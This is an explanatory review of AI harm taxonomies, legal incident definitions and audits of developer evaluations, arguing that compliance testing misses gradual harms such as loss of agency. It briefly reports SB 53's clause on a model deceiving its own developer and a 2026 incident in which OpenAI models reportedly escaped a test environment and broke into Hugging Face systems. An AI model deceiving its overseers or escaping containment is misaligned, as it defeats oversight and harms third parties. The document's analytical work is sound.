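# Harm taxonomies in AI risk assessment and the harms that compliance tests miss

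## Harm, risk and what compliance testing checks

A harm taxonomy is an organised list of the ways an AI system can leave people, groups or institutions worse off, with rules for assigning cases to categories. AI companies use these lists to decide what to test before releasing a model, regulators use them to decide which events companies must report, and researchers use them to sort past cases. The lists agree most on physical injury and financial loss, and much less on how to treat cases where a person gradually stops making their own decisions or the public no longer knows which sources to believe.

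The gaps matter because much testing is compliance-focused evaluation, which is scoped to what a law, a standard or a reporting template requires. A company with limited staff will reasonably start by testing what it has to document. If the requirements omit some kind of harm, a model can pass every required test and still cause that harm, even if no one was careless.

### Hazard, risk and harm

Suppose a claimant asks a chatbot whether a small amount of savings rules out a housing benefit. The chatbot gives last year's savings limit, which was lower, and the claimant doesn't apply. Three months later an adviser at a community centre spots the mistake. By then the claimant has lost three months of benefit, at €300 a month.

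A harm is a setback to the interests of a person, group or institution that has already occurred. Here it is the €900 loss and whatever followed from it, such as late rent and lost sleep. A hazard is whatever could cause a harm. Here it is a chatbot that gives out-of-date rules in a confident tone to people who can't easily check them, and it existed before the claimant asked anything. Risk combines the chance that a harm will occur with how bad it would be. If 10,000 people a year ask about the benefit, and 1 in 100 act on the wrong limit and lose €900 each, the expected loss is 10,000 × 0.01 × €900, or €90,000 a year. One person losing €90,000 would give the same figure, which is a good reason to report probability and severity separately as well as their product.

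The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to standardise this vocabulary. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event that results in actual harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses count as hazards. If the adviser had caught the error before the claimant lost any money, the conversation would have been only a hazard. The paper is not quite consistent, because its annex uses "harm" for both potential and actual harm.

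Other lists use the term "harm" more loosely. In *Risks vs. Harms*, Pownall and Kanayama (2025) give examples they collected while working on AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. A Microsoft taxonomy classes "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. A 2023 paper on societal-scale risks by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell lists security breaches alongside monetary loss and reputational damage, although a breach does not necessarily hurt anyone. A Google DeepMind paper on language models uses "risk" and "harm" interchangeably. Pownall and Kanayama are slightly imprecise themselves when they describe risks as negative impacts that "will occur", since many risks never result in harm.

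Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) also mix causes with harms in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, a set of voluntary guidelines from the University of California, Berkeley. Under "harm factors" they list a cause, correlated robustness failures (many systems breaking in the same way at once), alongside a harm, impacts on societal trust. They acknowledge that their topics overlap and do not cover the whole field.

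In the benefits case, stale training data and a missing link to a human adviser are causes, and lost income is a harm. When a list puts them side by side, people are more likely to count a test of the cause as a test of the harm. A developer could measure the chatbot's accuracy on benefits questions precisely and still not know who lost money, or whether claimants had stopped checking the answers.

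### Two accounts of harm

Philosophers have two main accounts of harm. On the counterfactual account, an event harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. The housing benefit case fits this account easily, because without the wrong answer the claimant would have applied and would have €900 more. On the rival account, which Joel Feinberg set out in *Harm to Others* (1984), an event harms a person if it sets back one of their interests. Interests are the things in which a person has a real stake, such as health, income, a basic level of mental competence and freedom from interference.

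Both accounts treat the €900 as a harm, but they differ on cases that develop slowly. Suppose the same claimant switches to a better chatbot, whose answers are nearly always right, and uses it for two years. The claimant first asks it which benefits to claim, then how to reply to the landlord, then whether to take a job, and by the end seldom forms a view before asking.

This is hard to classify as a harm under the counterfactual account. Removing any one conversation would make no noticeable difference to the claimant. If all of them were removed, nobody can say how the claimant would have fared, because they might have got by alone or relied on a brother-in-law with worse information. The claimant is probably better off financially. The claimant's own opinion can't settle the question either, since someone who has got used to delegating may sincerely prefer it.

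An account based on interests works better because an evaluator can pick out one interest, such as the ability to form one's own judgments, and ask what has happened to it regardless of the person's finances. But it doesn't fully solve the problem. Feinberg's test for a setback is whether the interest is in a worse condition than it would otherwise have been in, so the evaluator still has to make a counterfactual comparison, though a narrower one. Someone also has to decide which interests count, since most people who own a calculator have lost some skill at long division and few of them would call that a harm.

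### Three harms that build up slowly

Loss of agency is a reduced ability to form one's own judgments and act on one's own values. It can happen in an afternoon or over two years. For example, a claimant thinks a refusal was unfair and wants to appeal, mostly on principle. A chatbot replies that appeals are stressful and seldom worth the money, and the claimant drops the idea without considering whether money was the reason to appeal.

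Epistemic degradation is a decline in how well people, or a society, form and check beliefs. For example, members of a tenants' group chat might paste in chatbot answers about the savings limit, some of them correct, and stop opening the official guidance. A wrong figure then circulates for months, and when one member posts the right figure, the group has no agreed way to settle the matter. The group is harmed both by the false belief and by losing the habit of checking the guidance, which would have corrected it.

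Erosion of institutional trust is a loss of public confidence in bodies such as courts, the press, universities or government. Claimants who relied on the chatbot receive refusal letters, conclude that the benefits office changes its rules arbitrarily, and stop applying for benefits they are entitled to. The office did nothing wrong in this example. If it had been changing its rules arbitrarily, the loss of confidence would have been justified and harder to call a harm.

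These harms are usually diffuse. They build up across many small events and don't show up in any single one, which makes them hard to catch through incident reports. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) reviewed how regulators and databases define and track AI failures. They observe that providers may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, in which case detection depends entirely on reports from the people affected. But a tenant with a false belief about the savings limit doesn't know there is anything to report.

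### What the legal lists contain

Three of the main lists define events that companies or authorities record after they happen: the OECD's definition of an AI incident, the "serious incident" in the European Union's AI Act, and the "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, by contrast, covers risks that companies should assess before release. Although incident definitions are not test plans, they affect what companies monitor and investigate, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, and a company that must report a type of event has an obvious reason to test for it. There is still a reasonable case for keeping a definition short when it triggers legal duties.

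| List | Loss of agency | Epistemic degradation | Erosion of institutional trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI incident" | Partly, as harm to mental health or a breach of rights | Partly, as mis- and disinformation that breaches rights | Partly, as harm to democratic processes or communities |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Partly, if it infringes fundamental-rights law | Mostly left out | Mostly left out |
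| EU Code of Practice | Partly, as harmful manipulation | Partly, as harmful manipulation | Partly, as an effect of manipulation or a further risk to society |
| California SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Left out | Left out | Left out |

The OECD definition is the broadest. It covers any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, even indirectly, to injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or "harm to property, communities or the environment". None of the three slow harms appears by name. In the notes to the definition, however, Perset and Aranda put psychological harm under health, and mis- and disinformation under breaches of fundamental rights. They put harm to democratic processes under infrastructure in countries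 that treat elections as critical infrastructure, and under communities elsewhere. Financial harm goes under property, so the definition covers the claimant's €900.

The tenants' group chat probably doesn't meet the definition, because it is hard to say whose fundamental rights a wrong savings limit has breached. The paper's annex, which draws on more than 30 existing frameworks, goes further than the definition. It includes damage to public trust in an organisation as a reputational harm, and damage to the rule of law or to a community's social fabric as a harm to the public interest. It also has an entry for cumulative effects. According to the notes, the phrase "series of events" is there because smaller incidents could add up to a serious one. This helps only if somebody has recorded the smaller incidents.

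The AI Act's wording is close to the OECD's but narrower. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, to the infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or to "serious harm to property or the environment". The Act omits the OECD's word "communities", which offered the easiest way to include damage to public trust. The €900 would be unlikely to count as serious harm to property.

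The fundamental-rights clause is the broadest. It requires neither bodily injury nor a minimum loss, and it could cover some harms to agency, such as when a system exploits personal data to steer a vulnerable person's choices in breach of data protection law. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, a law firm's note, gives the more conventional examples of discriminatory loan approvals and privacy violations. Someone who willingly lets a chatbot make their decisions has suffered no obvious infringement of their rights. Article 5 of the Act protects agency directly by banning manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. But this ban doesn't add a category to the incident list.

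The Digital Omnibus on AI, a European Union regulation in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act but left the definition of a serious incident and the main reporting duty in Article 73 unchanged. It did change who receives some of the reports. The Commission's AI Office now receives them for high-risk systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and for high-risk systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines.

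The amendments postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the postponed rules include the ones that determine which systems are high-risk. So in December 2026 the duty appears to apply to hardly any systems. The list of sensitive uses includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate entitlement to benefits, but most likely not a general-purpose chatbot that answers a question about benefits.

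The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, from September 2025, says the purpose of Article 73 is early warning, so that authorities can identify "potentially harmful patterns". Diffuse harms consist of such patterns, but authorities receive the reports that would reveal them only when a single case is already serious.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains. The postponement does not affect this duty. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice addresses the same providers. A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu from the time of the Code's publication describes the chapter as one way to comply with the Act's obligations for models with systemic risk,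 which roughly means large-scale risk that comes from a model's advanced capabilities and can spread widely. Signing is voluntary. The European Union notes in the Omnibus that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, although providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

Companies that sign the Code must assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control here means that humans can no longer direct or shut down a model, not that users lose control over their own choices. Harmful manipulation, the risk that matters here, means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The Code lists damage to democratic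 processes as a possible result.

This is the closest any of the four lists comes to requiring a test of agency or of what people believe, because signatories have to run model evaluations as part of their analysis of each risk. It fits deliberate influence campaigns well but not the benefits claimant, where nobody was trying to distort anything, or the tenants' group chat, which involves no targeting. The Code also asks signatories to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A company could identify falling trust in institutions as one of these and would then have to assess it, but whether to identify it is largely the company's own judgment.

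California's SB 53 is the narrowest. In the June 2026 wording given by Sidhu and colleagues, a critical safety incident is one of four things: (1) tampering with or theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) that results in death or bodily injury; (2) harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; (3) loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; or (4) a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer, outside a test designed to elicit them, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

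All three slow harms fall outside this definition. The deception clause protects developers and their monitoring, so a chatbot that misled a million users about their benefits would not trigger it. The single-incident condition excludes accumulated harm almost by design. SB 53 is more forward-looking than the EU definition in one respect, because the deception clause makes an event reportable before anyone is harmed. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, adopts the same definition.

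### Voluntary frameworks that name trust

Voluntary guidance covers a wider range of harms. In its Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists information integrity as a risk and notes under that heading that false content can erode public trust in true evidence. NIST also mentions over-reliance on AI systems, which is a good part of loss of agency in practice, but only as one of several problems under a broader risk it calls human-AI configuration. The Berkeley profile lists "impacts to societal trust or democratic processes" among the factors that could lead to significant, severe or catastrophic harm. Barrett and colleagues also recognise that risks to individuals can become catastrophic by accumulating across many people, a point absent from SB 53.

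Neither framework requires a test of societal trust. NIST's profile is a set of suggested actions. Several of the actions that Barrett and colleagues reproduce involve testing, such as comparing a model's output with known facts or evaluating whether users can tell where content came from. The second comes close to testing for epistemic degradation, but neither measures confidence in an institution. The Berkeley profile uses "should" for recommendations, though its high-priority steps are the minimum expected of anyone who adopts it.

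One of those steps is to identify whether a model could have severe effects, including on societal trust. It appears in the part of the profile on identifying risks and estimating their likelihood and size. The later part on evaluating systems has entries for safety, security, transparency, explainability, privacy and fairness, but none for trust in institutions. For a model's capability to manipulate people, the list of harm factors refers developers to an example of testing, the dangerous-capability evaluations that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. For societal trust, the list describes how large-scale manipulation through false images and text could cause harm and cites research on it, but no comparable test.

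The profile does call for developers to track important risks "even if they cannot yet be measured", and NIST's framework calls for them to document the risks they will not or cannot measure. This sensible advice keeps societal trust under consideration, whereas the legal lists mostly omit it. But a developer can record societal trust as a serious concern, note that no accepted metric exists, review the entry from time to time and release the model while still following the guidance on measurement.

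## Taxonomies built from published literature, regulation and ethical theory

The harms a taxonomy includes depend heavily on the material its builders started with. Some builders start from incidents or users' posts. Those who start from documents mostly use earlier research, laws and company policies, or ethical theory, and each of these leaves different gaps.

### Making one list out of 74

The largest taxonomy built from research is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted them into 7 domains and 24 subdomains. They searched for frameworks, extracted every risk in them, coded the risks against a starting framework, revised the categories that didn't work,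 and defined the final categories.

The team registered its protocol in April 2024, then searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for documents that combined terms for AI, for taxonomies or reviews, and for risk or harm. Together with citation searches and expert suggestions, this produced 17,288 records. Two people screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their decisions and showed them the records most likely to be relevant first. They stopped once relevant records no longer appeared, leaving 9,343 unread. The software had ranked one of four papers the team already knew to be important several thousand places down, so they switched to a different model, which showed them the paper almost immediately. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Expert recommendations up to December 2025 added another 31.

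The search excluded documents in languages other than English and documents about a single sector, location or kind of risk. The team added the rule about single kinds of risk after registering the protocol. The rule is sensible for comparing broad frameworks, but it excludes a paper solely about how chatbots affect people's judgment. Slow harms get into the Repository only if a general list includes them.

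For each document, a member of the team copied every named risk into a spreadsheet with its description and page number, keeping the original wording where possible. Both categories and subcategories count as risks, so a framework that lists "privacy risks" and then several kinds of privacy risk adds several rows, and another framework may add much the same rows again. The total of 1,725 therefore includes many overlapping entries.

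The team coded the risks using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. They picked a good existing framework, tried to place every extracted risk in it, and examined the risks that didn't fit. They started with a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, which was highly cited and unusually broad. It has six areas: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards, such as leaks of private data; misinformation; malicious uses; human-computer interaction; and environmental and socioeconomic harms.

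The risks that most often failed to fit the categories concerned security vulnerabilities, failures of governance, including races between developers, and AI systems that malfunction or pursue the wrong goals. The team revised the categories and coded the risks again, repeating this until all the relevant risks fitted. All six of Weidinger's areas are still recognisable in the final seven domains, and the new domain is AI system safety, failures and limitations.

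The team then wrote a definition for each subdomain. Subdomain 5.2, loss of human agency and autonomy, covers people delegating key decisions to AI systems, and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. Possible results include people feeling disempowered or "becoming cognitively enfeebled". The definition fits the benefits claimant who spends two years asking a chatbot what to do. The team could place 1,506 of the 1,725 risks (87%) in the taxonomy. The rest lacked detail or didn't meet the team's definition of a risk.

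The team also needed a second taxonomy, because some of the frameworks they found sort risks by cause and others by effect. For causes they started from Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI and revised it over three rounds. The result, the Causal Taxonomy, asks three questions about each risk:

- **Entity:** did a human or an AI system cause it?
- **Intent:** was it an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
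- **Timing:** did it arise before or after deployment?

Each question also has an "other" option. If someone uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, the risk has a human cause, is intentional and occurs after deployment. Across the database, existing frameworks attribute 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and place 62% after deployment and 13% before it. These percentages show what authors have written about, not how often the harms occur.

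### What the earlier lists passed on

*Ethical and social risks of harm from language models*, a longer report by Weidinger and colleagues from 2021, already included declining trust in shared information under misinformation, as a knock-on effect of false answers. This harm is close to epistemic degradation, and the Repository keeps it as subdomain 3.2, "pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality".

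However, the definition of 3.2 is narrower than its name. It describes highly personalised misinformation that creates filter bubbles, in which people see only what matches their existing beliefs. The tenants' group chat is neither personalised nor a filter bubble, so a coder following the definitions would probably file it under 3.1, false or misleading information. That would record that the figure was wrong, but not that people had stopped checking.

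Other taxonomies also draw on *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, a 2023 review by Renee Shelby and colleagues. It groups harms by how people and societies experience them, in five themes: representational harms such as stereotyping, allocative harms such as a refused loan, poorer service for some groups, interpersonal harms such as loss of agency, and harms to social systems. The Repository uses the review mainly for its discrimination domain, for example to describe the alienation people feel when a system doesn't work for them.

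*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the Repository paper, gives figures by subdomain for the 65 frameworks it had covered by March 2025. A third of the frameworks mentioned loss of agency, but it made up only 3% of the risks. Pollution of the information ecosystem appeared in 16% of frameworks and made up 1% of the risks. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63% of frameworks. A single framework is therefore likely to omit epistemic degradation. Even in the 2026 version, the average framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains.

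Erosion of institutional trust has no subdomain. The definition of subdomain 3.2 mentions weakened political processes, and 7.4, on lack of transparency, mentions mistrust, but mistrust that comes from not understanding an AI system is different from mistrust of a court. Slattery and colleagues give "damage to political and economic institutions" as an example of a description too broad to code in the Causal Taxonomy. Their objection is fair, because the phrase doesn't specify who did what, or when. But authors often describe harm to institutions this way, so a method that requires specific descriptions will tend to leave out such harm.

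### Starting from rules

Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024) built the taxonomy in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* from eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and mainland China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. They searched every line for named risks without using a starting framework. They did not use language models in the analysis because they wanted to avoid invented content.

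One of their examples shows how the team merged policies. OpenAI prohibits tailored legal, medical or financial advice that a qualified professional has not reviewed. Google's policy for its Gemma models prohibits unlicensed professional practice and misleading claims of expertise. The team combined these rules into shared categories for legal, medical and financial advice, and added accounting and government services, which only Google's policy mentions. All five are grouped under "advice in heavily regulated industries", which is part of "operational misuse" within "system and operational risks". The full hierarchy has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories from top to bottom. The wrong answer about housing benefit would probably go under government services.

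The total of 314 categories is less impressive given that the team produced 42% of them by combining lists. It crossed types of privacy violation with types of sensitive data to get 72 categories, and discriminatory activities with 20 protected characteristics to get another 60. These combinations are useful for writing varied test questions, but the number of categories for a harm doesn't show how much regulators worry about it.

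Zeng, Klyman and colleagues found that company policies seldom describe overreliance on AI in detail. None of the 16 policies covered the disempowerment of workers, such as undue surveillance or worse job quality, although the White House's 2023 executive order on AI did. The EU AI Act's binding requirements covered only 7 of the 45 mid-level categories, whereas EU rules mentioned 23 when the team also counted recitals, which are explanatory and non-binding. A company that tests only for what the Act requires would therefore miss most of the risk categories that EU rules mention.

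The team used companies' acceptable use policies, which restrict what users may do, and left out the frameworks that companies use to decide whether a model is safe to release. Most of the resulting categories therefore describe a user who asks for something bad.

*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turns the taxonomy into a benchmark of 5,694 prompts, each written to show a clearly risky intention, and gives a model full marks for refusing. In one prompt, a bank asks the model to decide whether a customer with a given income and credit score should get a loan. Measuring refusal is reasonable there, but it doesn't help assess how a model responds to a claimant who asks whether to take a job, because the question is innocent and a refusal would leave the claimant without an answer.

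### Starting from ethical theory

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) presents the HARM66+ taxonomy and claims that compliance-oriented evaluations often miss loss of agency, epistemic degradation and erosion of institutional trust. In the paper's illustration, a university uses AI to grade essays, and standard checks look at data quality, bias and security. Mapping the system to HARM66+ identifies further risks, such as students losing agency, becoming dependent on the system for knowledge, and losing trust in credentials. The example is plausible, but Khan and Prithula do not audit any actual evaluations, so they have not shown that evaluations often miss these harms.

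The taxonomy has about 66 types of harm in 11 categories. Five categories concern the world around individuals: the environment, digital technology, infrastructure, the economy, and society and politics. The other six concern individuals themselves: their bodies, minds, reputations, relationships, political and legal position, and finances. Khan and Prithula then assess each category under 11 ethical theories, including utilitarianism (based on acts' effects on total well-being), deontology (based on duties) and the ethics of care (based on relationships and dependence). They record whether each theory condemns the harm directly, indirectly or only under certain conditions, or is neutral.

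Khan and Prithula convert these judgments to numbers and report strong consensus for nine categories and moderate consensus for the other two. Their averages match a scale of 3 for direct condemnation, 2 for indirect and 1 for conditional. The category containing loss of agency scores 2.27. The statistical test for consensus is weak because it only checks whether the average differs from zero. No theory was scored as neutral on any category, so every score was at least 1 and the test was almost certain to find a difference. The ratings also depend on Khan and Prithula's own reading of the theories. They apply to whole categories, so loss of agency gets the same score as wrongful legal action.

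Two other parts of HARM66+ are more useful. One is a separate classification of victims into seven classes: individuals, groups, institutions, non-human life, natural systems, built systems, and social constructs. Social constructs include the perceived legitimacy of people and institutions, and "epistemic foundations", meaning shared methods for finding out what is true, such as journalism and peer review. With this classification an evaluator can record that the tenants' chat harmed both the tenants and their shared way of settling questions, while most other lists can record only the harm to the tenants.

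The other useful part is how the taxonomy treats reversibility and duration. Khan and Prithula rank the 11 categories by reversibility, from environmental harm (the least reversible) to financial harm (the most). They call harm short-term if it is temporary, medium-term if it lasts one to ten years, and long-term if it is permanent or spans generations. They note that institutional distrust often lasts for generations. The benefits office could repay the claimant's €900 in an afternoon but would need much longer to win back people who have stopped applying, so ranking these cases by money lost would put them in the wrong order.

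These are broad judgments about categories, not measurements, and harms within a category vary considerably. For example, a small debt is easier to recover from than bankruptcy. The theories also disagree about how much the attributes matter. A utilitarian gives a lasting harm more weight because the suffering adds up, while a strict deontologist thinks a broken duty is equally wrong however long its effects last.

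### Where the three slow harms go

The table shows the closest place for each harm in the five schemes. For AIR 2024 it uses the level with 16 categories.

| Scheme | Loss of agency | Epistemic degradation | Erosion of institutional trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues (2021, 2022) | Partly, under human-computer interaction | Partly, under misinformation | No place of its own |
| Shelby and colleagues (2023) | Named, as an interpersonal harm | Partly, as harm to social systems through information | Partly, as political and civic harm |
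| MIT Domain Taxonomy | Named, in subdomain 5.2 | Named in subdomain 3.2, but with a narrow definition | No place of its own |
| AIR 2024 | No category of its own; closest are manipulation and operational misuse | No category of its own; closest are deception and manipulation | No category of its own; closest is political usage |
| HARM66+ | Named, as loss of individual control, agency and choice | Named, as collapse of epistemic trust | Partly, as attack against social institutions |

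The taxonomies cover loss of agency best and erosion of institutional trust worst. Even HARM66+ includes only an "attack" on institutions, which suggests an attacker, and the benefits office case had none. The list of victims in HARM66+ partly makes up for this.

AIR 2024 is the scheme closest to the rules that companies and governments write, and it has no separate category for any of the three at this level. This fits the claim about compliance testing, but it is evidence only about documents, and a company could test for more than its policies mention.

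### Design choices

The Repository's two taxonomies are the most serious attempt to separate causes from harms, but they don't fully succeed. The Domain Taxonomy is meant to cover effects, yet it includes lack of robustness, lack of transparency and governance failure, which are causes. HARM66+ also mixes the two, listing exposure to cyberattack beside job loss. Taxonomy builders probably include causes because a list of harms alone would give developers little to fix.

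The Causal Taxonomy also has difficulty classifying slow harms. When the claimant gradually hands decisions to the chatbot, neither side alone is the cause. Slattery and colleagues put such cases under "other", which the 2026 version defines to include risks from human-AI interaction. That category also includes risks whose cause is ambiguous or unspecified. It contains 21% of the coded risks, but the figure doesn't show how many arise from interaction and how many are just vaguely described.

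A taxonomy's builder must also decide whether a case can have more than one label. The Repository's domains overlap by design, so disinformation written with AI belongs under both misinformation and malicious use, but the coders put each risk only in the most relevant subdomain. This makes the percentages add up, but it probably undercounts loss of agency (subdomain 5.2). The definitions of overreliance and false information both include damage to autonomy as a consequence, yet risks filed under either aren't counted under 5.2.

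In HARM66+, one case can be given several labels. Khan and Prithula classify the example of students who lose agency to an automated decision system directly as loss of control and agency. They add cognitive manipulation as a harm it contributes to and algorithmic discrimination as a conditional harm. They then work from the taxonomy back to the case, asking whether each remaining type might apply, and find breach of trust and failures of due process. This second step is the better reason to have a long list, because it makes an evaluator consider harms that nobody had mentioned. The drawback is that almost any system can appear to cause almost any harm, and someone still has to decide which labels to test.

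Textbook advice is that categories should be mutually exclusive, so that each case fits only one, and exhaustive, so that each case fits at least one. Exclusive categories make counting easier but don't suit harms that overlap. Khan and Prithula say that their categories are exclusive, but fraud appears under both corporate and personal financial harm. They base their claim on a "non-reducibility test", which checks whether removing a category leaves some harm that can no longer be expressed without losing moral meaning. Every category passed, which shows that each is needed, but needed categories can still overlap.

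Claims to be exhaustive are just as hard to check. Khan and Prithula report that HARM66+ has a category for every harm in a collection of more than 1,500 AI incidents, and for the harms in 16 major works of science fiction. But a broad enough category can fit any harm, and "societal and cultural erosion" is very broad. The Repository team, more modestly, publish how many risks they could not place and say they have not tested whether outside coders would apply the categories consistently. Their database leaves out likelihood and severity, which experts have since rated by subdomain.

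Finally, builders have to choose how much a taxonomy may change. Khan and Prithula keep their upper levels fixed and allow new types only underneath, so that results from different years remain comparable. The Repository is revised more freely, and MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists four versions between August 2024 and December 2025, starting with about 770 risks from 43 frameworks. Frequent revision suits a fast-moving field but can make references to a taxonomy's categories ambiguous. In the journal article, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, but the two numbers are swapped on the project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* An auditor who reports testing for 4.2 should therefore say which version they used.

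A taxonomy built from rules becomes outdated when the rules change. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had been the only source for AIR 2024's category on disempowering workers. Workers' interests had not changed, but anyone updating the taxonomy strictly by its original method would have to find another document that mentions the harm or drop the category.

### Who chooses the categories

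Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that no taxonomy is neutral, because institutions with their own incentives build taxonomies for particular purposes, and the vocabulary then spreads. They write that companies' taxonomies often serve operational needs such as complying with regulation. They also mention the Repository and AIR 2024, but with the milder point that any taxonomy affects what people notice and where they look for solutions. If a taxonomy places risk inside the model, people will look for a technical fix. Domino and Weedon see this in the reaction to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Much of the early discussion was about a rogue agent, although human decisions about the test's design had contributed to the incident.

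People who build harm taxonomies mostly concede that taxonomies tend to reflect their creators' goals and biases. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), from the AIAAIC incident project, says this of existing taxonomies. The builders argue that their methods limit the bias.

Slattery and colleagues searched systematically for existing frameworks and coded risks as the original authors worded them. This limits the influence of the team's own preferences but keeps those of the original authors. In the 65-framework version, 46 of the corresponding authors were in the United States, the United Kingdom, China or Germany, and the most common affiliation was Google DeepMind, which also produced the starting framework. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that a starting framework shapes how researchers see the risks.

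Zeng, Klyman and colleagues base their list of risks on documents that governments and companies have adopted, which gives it practical relevance. For the same reason, the list includes "subverting state authority", from Chinese rules, alongside self-harm. They note that some of what Chinese regulators require of companies amounts to censorship, and that covering more categories is not always better.

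Khan and Prithula argue that if 11 ethical theories all condemn a harm, its place on the list doesn't depend on any one of them. They say this pluralism helps give the taxonomy legitimacy across cultures. But they chose the theories and did the rating themselves, and most of the theories are Western, with none from Confucian, Buddhist or Ubuntu ethics.

The objection is strongest where a gap matches the interests of whoever wrote the source documents. The missing category for workers is the clearest case, since AI companies have an obvious reason not to prohibit using their own products to disempower workers. A list built only from company policies would have hidden this gap, which shows up in AIR 2024 because the team also read government documents. Mixing sources with different interests is a practical answer to Domino and Weedon, and a better one than claiming neutrality.

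Incentives explain the gap on institutional trust less well. University researchers with no evident stake in the matter built the Repository, yet it has no subdomain for institutional trust. This is probably because the source frameworks describe harm to institutions too vaguely for a method that requires specific statements. Involving a wider range of people would help only if someone also wrote a definition that coders could apply, including a rule for distinguishing deserved from undeserved loss of confidence in an institution.

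## Audits of what AI evaluations cover

Laws, policies and taxonomies show what companies might test for. Researchers have audited AI evaluations to find out what companies do test for, usually by checking a large set of model reports or test questions against a list of harms. Such an audit can find gaps only in the categories on its list. For example, if the list omits loss of trust in institutions, the audit can't show whether anyone tests for it.

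### What developers report

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with model releases and 248 later sources, mostly papers and leaderboards from outside the company. They checked each for seven dimensions of social impact: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental effects, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

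A report scored 0 on a dimension it did not mention and 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias. It scored 2 for a concrete result, such as a score on a named benchmark, and 3 if it also explained the method well enough for a reader to interpret the result. The scores measure how much detail a report gives. Reuel and colleagues did not judge the quality of the tests.

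Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64, but the scoring method favored third parties. Every model release was scored on all seven dimensions, with zeros for those not tested, while third-party papers were scored only on the dimensions they set out to test. A developer that thoroughly tested only bias would average 0.43, while a university team that did the same would average 3.

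The average for developers is therefore low mostly because they often reported nothing. Across the 186 releases and seven dimensions, developers reported nothing in 873 of 1,302 possible cases (67%). Half of the releases had nothing on sensitive content, which was the best-covered dimension. For bias, 67% of releases had nothing, compared with 83% for privacy and 92% for the working conditions of data workers. Among the large companies, Google averaged 1.30 across the dimensions, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. The three xAI models in the sample scored zero on every dimension.

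Reporting has also declined, most clearly on the environment. The average score for environmental costs was 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 three years later. A changing mix of developers could explain some of this drop, since only four models in the sample came out in the 2022 quarter, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within single companies. Meta reported on bias in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models but only vaguely for its most recent release. Across the sample, the average score for bias declined less steadily, falling from 1.5 to 0.32 between the third quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2025, then rising to 1.09 the next quarter.

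Developers sometimes publish evaluation results after a model's release. OpenAI published its fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model. By then, many people had already chosen to use it.

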